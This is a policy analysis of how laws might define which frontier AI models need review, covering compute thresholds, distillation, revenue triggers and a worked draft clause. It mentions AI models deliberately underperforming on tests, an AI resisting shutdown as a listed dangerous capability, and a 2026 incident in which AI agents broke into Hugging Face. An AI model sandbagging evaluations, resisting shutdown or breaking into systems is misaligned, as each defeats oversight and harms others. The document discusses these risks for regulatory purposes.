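In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, so the smaller model can gain much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the computation. Suppose training a "teacher" with 500 billion parameters took 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Generating a trillion tokens of training data with it takes about 10²⁴ operations. Training a "student" with 50 billion parameters on five trillion tokens, including that data, takes another 1.5 × 10²⁴. The student's total is 2.5 × 10²⁴, a quarter of the EU threshold.

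The EU guidelines count the compute used to generate non-public synthetic training data, but explicitly exclude the compute used to train the model that generated it. New York's original law treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too. The New York State Senate's text defined this to cover a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the larger one. Applying that definition would have required comparing the two models. The state dropped the provision in March 2026, which made the law easier to apply but also easier to avoid through distillation.

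#### Computation spent on answering

Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses to answer a question. A reasoning model can give a better answer to a hard problem by using more of it. For instance, GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 more than tripled between its lowest and highest reasoning settings. The model was identical at both settings, so any threshold based on training compute would apply equally to both.

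Someone who wanted to misuse a model would choose the high setting if they could afford it. A compute trigger does not cover that choice or the tools and permissions that a customer adds.

### The defence of a crude measure

The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality and capability. It still considers a compute threshold the most suitable approach for now, because compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily.

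California's law requires a state department to recommend updates to the definitions each year and to prefer definitions that are simple, that a developer can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. AGI levels currently meet none of these three criteria.

Compute is also harder for a model to understate than performance. A low test setting or deliberate underperformance can reduce a model's test score, but neither changes the number of operations its developer used to train it. A company could still report a false total, but its chips, electricity use and cloud bills would leave evidence.

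Critics and defenders of compute thresholds disagree less than they seem to. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute as a first filter for selecting models to examine more closely, but argue that it should not determine by itself which safeguards a model needs. On that view, catching a harmless model is tolerable because its developer only has to do some paperwork and testing.

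That defence works for models that the filter wrongly includes, but not for dangerous models that it misses, such as the distilled student at 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which may never receive a closer examination. The Center for Data Innovation proposes that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. This definition would better describe what legislators care about, but developers could no longer calculate in advance whether the law applied to their next model. Every developer would have to run a test to find out.

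### Using the developer as the trigger

The $500 million revenue condition applies to the company that makes the model rather than to the model itself. Revenue appears in audited accounts, and a large company can afford lawyers and safety staff. The state laws count the revenue of affiliates, so a large technology company cannot avoid the condition by placing its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary.

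Revenue is a weak guide to danger, though. A company could start work in January 2027, raise $2 billion and release a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations that October. Because it had no revenue in 2026, it would not be a large developer at the time of release. It would have to publish the basic report and disclose serious incidents, but it would not have to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that the state may then need more laws.

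A spending threshold would identify that start-up sooner. New York originally defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $5 million on compute for at least one frontier model and more than $100 million on compute for frontier models in total. The start-up would probably have met that definition before it finished its model. Spending is harder for outsiders to see than revenue, but investors and cloud suppliers keep records of it.

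In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan go further and argue that regulation should focus on the company's activities as a whole instead of on each model. This approach would have suited the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, in which agents based partly on an unreleased prototype broke into Hugging Face. A rule for the company would already have covered how OpenAI ran its tests, even though the prototype did not fit a rule for released models.

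A trigger based on the developer cannot replace one based on the model if the law's purpose is to review releases. A large AI company may release dozens of products a year, most of them minor, and someone still has to decide which ones to review. A developer-based trigger also misses anyone who downloads a capable model and modifies it with little compute. The EU guidelines treat such a person as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute, which is far more than a small group would need to remove a model's safeguards.

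### Anthropic's condition based on harm

In October 2026, news emerged that Anthropic was lobbying for a federal bill with a different kind of trigger. The bill would let the government block a model's release only if the model risked causing $1 billion in damage or killing or injuring more than 50 people, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, which relays a report by Politico. The risk would have to come from one of several specified sources, such as creating or releasing a biological weapon. An independent evaluator registered with the Department of Commerce would periodically assess the company and its models.

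The figures closely match the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk, but the consequence is much stronger. In California, a company that finds such a risk must describe how it manages the risk. Under Anthropic's proposal, the finding could stop the release. It is the only live proposal in this section that would let officials block a specific model before the public could use it.

A trigger based on deaths and dollar losses doesn't require deciding which humans a system should match. It is also closer to the purpose of a review than a trigger based on compute or general intelligence. In principle, it could apply to a narrow program that designs toxic molecules, if the law covered narrow systems.

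"Risk" is the hard term to define. Suppose experts think a model has a one in 10,000 chance of contributing to an attack that kills a million people. The expected number of deaths is 100, twice the figure in the bill, yet the most likely outcome by far is that nobody dies. Officials could disagree about whether to block or release the model. A drafter would have to state how likely the harm must be and whether to compare it with the harm already possible using other available models. Even then, the evaluator would have little past experience to check a forecast against.

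The evaluator's independence matters more here than under a transparency law, because the company could lose a product worth billions if the evaluator finds it dangerous. The proposal would let the company pay its evaluator as long as payment did not affect the evaluator's independence. That condition is right, but the proposal does not ensure that it is met. Assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a common fund, which worked in Gujarat, would protect their independence better.

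Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the wording. "Only if" both creates and limits the government's power, since officials could not block a model for displacing workers, deceiving its users on a small scale, or being more capable than anyone had expected. A company that expects to build very capable systems has good reason to prefer that limit. A legislature might also prefer the limit if it wants a power it can defend in court and accepts that the dangers it did not list will need another law.

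## Drafting a trigger for deployment review: a worked example

The draft trigger below is an illustration, not a recommendation, and a legislature would have to replace most of its figures with its own. It states a purpose, uses an easily applied filter to choose which models to test, applies a capability clause to those models, and sets stricter duties for deployments in which the model acts with less human approval.

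### Start with the harm

Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, advise lawmakers to identify the harm before they choose a rule, because the harm determines whom the rule should target. The draft therefore opens with this clause:

> The purpose of this law is to prevent AI systems from contributing to any single incident that kills more than 50 people.

Given this purpose, the law doesn't need to test accountancy or musical judgment, since neither is likely to cause deaths. If the purpose were to slow job losses, the law should measure expert performance at work. In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) praise the group for recognising that different AI policies need different criteria for inclusion.

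A drafter should also ask whether the law has to define AI at all. In *Defining Technologies of our Time*, Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026) point out that a law can often target the harm directly, whatever technology causes it. A law against fraud, for example, already covers fraud committed with a chatbot. A review before release does need a definition, because developers have to know which products to hold back.

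### A cheap first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute should be the first filter. They favor it because it gives advance notice, a cloud company can check it without seeing the model's design, and reducing it usually makes the model weaker. Compute also rises with cost, so the filter spares most small companies.

They also concede that compute is a very crude guide to risk. It predicts how well a model fits its training data, which predicts the model's abilities, which in turn predict the risk, and each of these predictions is imprecise. They conclude that a crude measure should trigger only light duties, such as notifying the regulator and running tests, and that companies should be able to drop precautions that prove unnecessary. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration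 before carrying out a full risk assessment.

Later work has found a growing gap in this approach, because models now gain much of their ability from the computation they use while answering. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warns that this shift could undermine laws that focus on the scale of initial training. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that training thresholds miss a class of highly capable deployments. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests keeping a threshold at 10²⁶ operations and adding a lower one, such as 10²⁴, for models whose later training lets them benefit from long reasoning.

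Heim and Koessler also advised counting only the initial training run, partly because later training usually added about 1% to the total. That advice has aged badly, as the gains from further training of Kimi K3 showed, so the draft counts all training:

> A developer must notify the regulator and submit a model for testing if its training used:
>
> (a) more than 10²⁵ operations;
>
> (b) more than 10²³ operations, mostly on biological sequences such as DNA; or
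>
> (c) more than 10²⁴ operations, with at least a tenth of the training text coming from a model that meets (a).

Paragraph (b) takes its figure from President Biden's 2023 executive order. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn report in *Beyond FLOPs* that a US Treasury rule on investment in China uses 10²⁴ for the same kind of model, so officials have not settled on a number. Heim and Koessler doubted that a compute threshold suits specialised biology models. These models need roughly a hundredth of the compute of general models, so a threshold low enough to include them may also include many university laboratories. Data quality also matters more for them than for general models.

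Paragraph (c) covers distillation. Its test is the amount of text, so nobody has to compare the abilities of two models, which New York's original law would have required.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ training operations by the end of 2028. A regulator could keep its workload steadier by testing only models within a factor of ten of the largest by training compute, or about 15 a year by the same forecast. But a dangerous model would then no longer qualify for testing once someone trained a much larger one, so the draft uses a fixed threshold that expires.

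### From acceptable risk to a capability threshold

The next clause has to identify the abilities that matter, because passing the filter doesn't show that a model is dangerous. The drafter also needs a reason for the level the clause sets.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends starting from the amount of risk that society will accept. Other industries state this as a number. American aviation guidance, for example, allows a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing at most once in a billion flight hours. For AI, the drafter would set a similar limit, map the steps from an ability to the harm, and look for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit.

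Suppose that five groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and that each has a 1% chance of success without AI. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 4.9%. If the legislature will accept an increase of one percentage point, AI may raise each group's chance to no more than about 1.2%. The capability threshold would then be the ability to make a group a fifth more likely to succeed.

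No practical test can detect such a small effect. Even the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues would probably have missed a doubling of the odds.

Safeguards make the threshold easier to test. If filters on dangerous requests keep 90% of the groups from getting any help, the chance for the other 10% could triple to 3% before the average passed 1.2%. The capability threshold could then be set at a tripling, as long as the filters worked that well. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends pairing a threshold for the model's ability with one for the performance of its safeguards.

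Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, with risk limits informing those thresholds but not determining them. Past incidents provide little data for such calculations, and a company whose release depends on an estimate has a reason to produce a low one. To make estimates harder to manipulate, a regulator could require different assessors to judge different steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it.

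*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a six-step procedure and applies it to AI-assisted cyberattacks. The procedure makes the assumptions easier to inspect, but it can't supply the missing record of incidents.

### The capability clause, written two ways

#### Expert AGI

> A system qualifies if it reaches the 90th percentile of experienced workers in at least eight of the ten task families on version 1.0 of the General Work Test.

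The clause works only if the law or its regulations also specify the following:

| Parameter | Choice in this draft |
|---|---|
| Tasks | The ten families in the earlier invented profile, from mathematics to learning a new job |
| Population | 400 adults in each family who have done that work for pay for at least two years |
| Share | Eight of the ten families, with equal weight |
| Score | The average of five attempts at each task |
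| Tools | People use the normal software of their job, without AI; the system uses the strongest set-up that testers can build in ten days |
| Test version | 1.0, which the regulator deposits with a third party and may not change during a review |

With 400 people tested on each task family, the margin of error at the 90th percentile is about three points either way. The test would need 4,000 people in all. If the task of learning a new job takes each person four weeks, that family alone would require 1,600 weeks of paid work, or more than 30 person-years. The regulator might have to repeat the test for version 2.0 of the system.

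The design that Burnell and colleagues propose would be cheaper because one general sample of adults could take every test. But it does not compare systems with skilled adults, so a law that used it would not measure Expert AGI as DeepMind defines it.

#### Named dangerous capabilities

The alternative clause adapts the 2023 executive order, which Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, quote and analyse:

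> A system qualifies if, with its safeguards off, it can:
>
> (a) substantially help a novice or a specialist to make or use a weapon capable of killing more than 50 people;
>
> (b) find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software, with no human guidance beyond the choice of target; or
>
> (c) keep running for more than 24 hours after its operators try to stop it.
>
> A system also qualifies if five specialists with $100,000 and 30 days could modify it to do any of these things. "Help" means help beyond what the tools available on 1 January 2023 could give.

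The executive order covered models that "could be easily modified" to show a dangerous ability, but did not define "easily". The draft specifies a team, a budget and a deadline. Its fixed date works like the 2023 baseline in Anthropic's policy on novel weapons. "Substantially" is still vague, so the regulator would have to publish a figure, such as the tripling in the example above, for each kind of weapon.

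### Duties that rise with autonomy

The duties for a system that qualifies under the capability clause would depend on how someone plans to deploy it. The draft describes each deployment arrangement in words because published autonomy scales use the same numbers to mean different things.

| Planned deployment | Duties of whoever deploys the system |
|---|---|
| A person reads the output and decides what to do | Submit test results and a description of the safeguards 30 days in advance |
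| The system acts, but a person approves each consequential action | Also show that the people approving actions catch mistakes that testers plant |
| The system acts without approval | Also pass an independent test of the whole system, declare its tools, accounts and spending limits, and obtain written permission |

The reviewers would also examine the system's tendencies, such as how readily it takes risks. Burnell and colleagues point out that these tendencies affect safety and that ability tests do not measure them. The tendencies matter most for an agent that nobody supervises.

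The draft defines deployment as giving a system to anyone outside the developer, or giving it access to the developer's own live systems.

### Five test cases

These cases are invented, and the leading model is somewhat stronger than the published evidence shows today's models to be.

- **Chatbot.** A developer used 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a leading model. It reaches the 90th percentile in eight task families and can find and exploit unknown software flaws. Customers can only read its answers.
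- **Unattended agent.** A shipping company gives the same model control of its orders and payments, and nobody approves them.
- **Biology program.** A laboratory used 5 × 10²³ operations to train a program that designs proteins, including toxic ones. It can't do anything else.
- **Distilled model.** A small company used 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model, largely on the leading model's answers. It kept most of the hacking ability but reaches the 90th percentile in only four families.
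- **Internal model.** A developer used 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model that runs AI experiments on its own computers and will never go on sale. It reaches the 90th percentile in nine families. The developer kept weapons and hacking material out of the training data, and tests find none of the listed dangers.

| Case | Passes a filter of 10²⁵ alone | Passes the full filter | Expert AGI clause | Named-dangers clause |
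|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Yes | Yes | Caught | Caught |
| Unattended agent | Yes | Yes | Caught | Caught |
| Biology program | No | Yes | Missed | Caught |
| Distilled model | No | Yes | Missed | Caught |
| Internal model | Yes | Yes | Caught | Missed |

If the filter had only its general compute threshold, nobody would test the biology program or the distilled model. Even with the Treasury's figure of 10²⁴ for biological models, the biology program would go untested.

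With a lower percentile, the Expert AGI clause might cover the distilled model, but no percentile would make it cover the biology program, which can't attempt most of the tasks. A model liability bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) has a similar gap, since it excludes models built for a single, well-defined task. The executive order's wording might not have covered the program either, because its example concerned help for "non-experts" and only a specialist could use this program. The draft therefore mentions specialists.

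The Expert AGI clause is also less reliable than the table suggests. The system in the earlier invented profile reached the 90th percentile in only six families, so the clause would not cover it, no matter how well it could hack.

The named-dangers clause misses the internal model because automated AI research is not on its list. A drafter could add it, but the clause would still miss other unlisted abilities. A measure of general performance would help cover them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as systems whose general performance is no more than a year behind the best. Testers can check this with existing benchmarks and without a human panel, so a regulator could use the definition to identify leading models for examination even if they show none of the listed dangers.

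Neither clause would cover the internal model if "deployment" meant only release to customers. *Beyond Training* cites an analysis that the EU's AI Act applies to internally used systems with only narrow exceptions, while some lawyers read the Act's research exemption more broadly. A new law can avoid that dispute by mentioning internal use explicitly.

Both clauses give the same result for the chatbot and the agent because the underlying model is the same. Only the table of duties distinguishes between them. It requires the chatbot's developer to submit documents and wait 30 days, and the shipping company to get written permission before the agent can spend money.

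### Error rates

Imagine that the regulator tests 200 models and that 10 of them truly qualify. The test catches 90% of those and clears 95% of the rest. On average, it gives these results:

- It finds 9 of the 10 models that qualify and misses 1.
- It clears about 180 of the other 190 and wrongly calls in 9 or 10.

About half of the models called in for review would be harmless, even though the test sounds accurate, because 190 of the 200 models are harmless. If only 2 of the 200 truly qualified, about 85% of those called in would be harmless.

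The regulator can move the pass mark, but reducing one error increases the other. The next table assumes that the test scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width:

| Share of harmless models cleared | Qualifying models found | Qualifying models missed | Harmless models called in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7.3 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 9.0 | 1.0 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 9.5 | 0.5 | 19 |
| 80% | 9.8 | 0.2 | 38 |

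On average, moving from the 95% row to the 90% row adds 9.5 unnecessary reviews and finds 0.5 more dangerous models. That is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model is at least 19 times as bad as reviewing a harmless one. Moving from the 90% row to the 80% row adds about 60 unnecessary reviews for each additional dangerous model found.

Koessler and colleagues advise a larger margin of safety when the harm would be severe and irreversible. The Dutch nuclear regulator's limits do this by requiring an accident that kills ten times as many people to be a hundred times less likely. A legislature worried about mass deaths might reasonably choose the 90% or even the 80% row if a wrong decision delays a developer by only a month. If a positive result led straight to a ban, even the 95% row would be hard to defend, because about half of the banned models would be harmless.

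The true number of misses would probably be higher. Heim and Koessler warn that it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, and a model may deliberately underperform. The calculation also leaves out dangerous models that never passed the filter. A better test would not find those, so the regulator should occasionally test a random sample of models below the filter.

### Modification and expiry

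A system must be reviewed again when it changes, but testing every small update would overwhelm the regulator. Heim and Koessler suggest repeating capability tests periodically and whenever a new version amounts to a new model family. The Future of Life Institute's bill uses the term "substantial alteration" for a change by someone other than the developer that materially affects a model's capabilities. The draft would require a new review for either kind of change, and also when anyone removes an approval step or gives the system new access to money or live systems, as the dental clinics did.

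The figures should also expire. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed. Bullock and colleagues describe how ordinary computers soon became that fast, and the Clinton administration had to raise the figure repeatedly. Eventually speed stopped being a useful measure, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a better arrangement. Its first compute thresholds would have applied until 1 January 2027, when a state agency was to set new ones. If the agency failed to act, the original thresholds would have stayed in force.

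In the draft, the compute figures, the list of dangers and the test version expire after two years, but the duty to undergo review does not. If the regulator has not replaced the expiring provisions by then, they stay in force for six more months while it explains the delay to the legislature. An American agency may need several months to several years to change a rule, so it would have to start well before the expiry date or get permission from Congress to use a faster procedure.

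### A checklist for any draft

1. **Purpose.** Which harm should the law prevent, and does the trigger measure something that contributes to it?
2. **Notice.** Can a developer tell before training whether the law is likely to apply?
3. **Comparison.** If the text mentions human or expert performance, does it specify the tasks, the people, the share of tasks and the version of the test?
4. **Set-up.** Do testers use the strongest tools and settings that a customer could obtain, with the safeguards off?
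5. **Coverage.** What happens to a narrow system, a distilled model and a model that never leaves its developer?
6. **Autonomy.** Do the duties become stricter when nobody approves the system's actions?
7. **Errors.** How many dangerous models will the test miss, how many harmless ones will it call in, and is the penalty fair at that error rate?
8. **Enforcement.** Curl and Rozenshtein ask whether anyone can observe compliance, who will enforce the rule, and whether the consequences will deter violations. They add that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity.
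9. **Modification.** Which changes reopen the review, and who must report them?
10. **Expiry.** When do the figures lapse, who replaces them, and what applies if nobody does?
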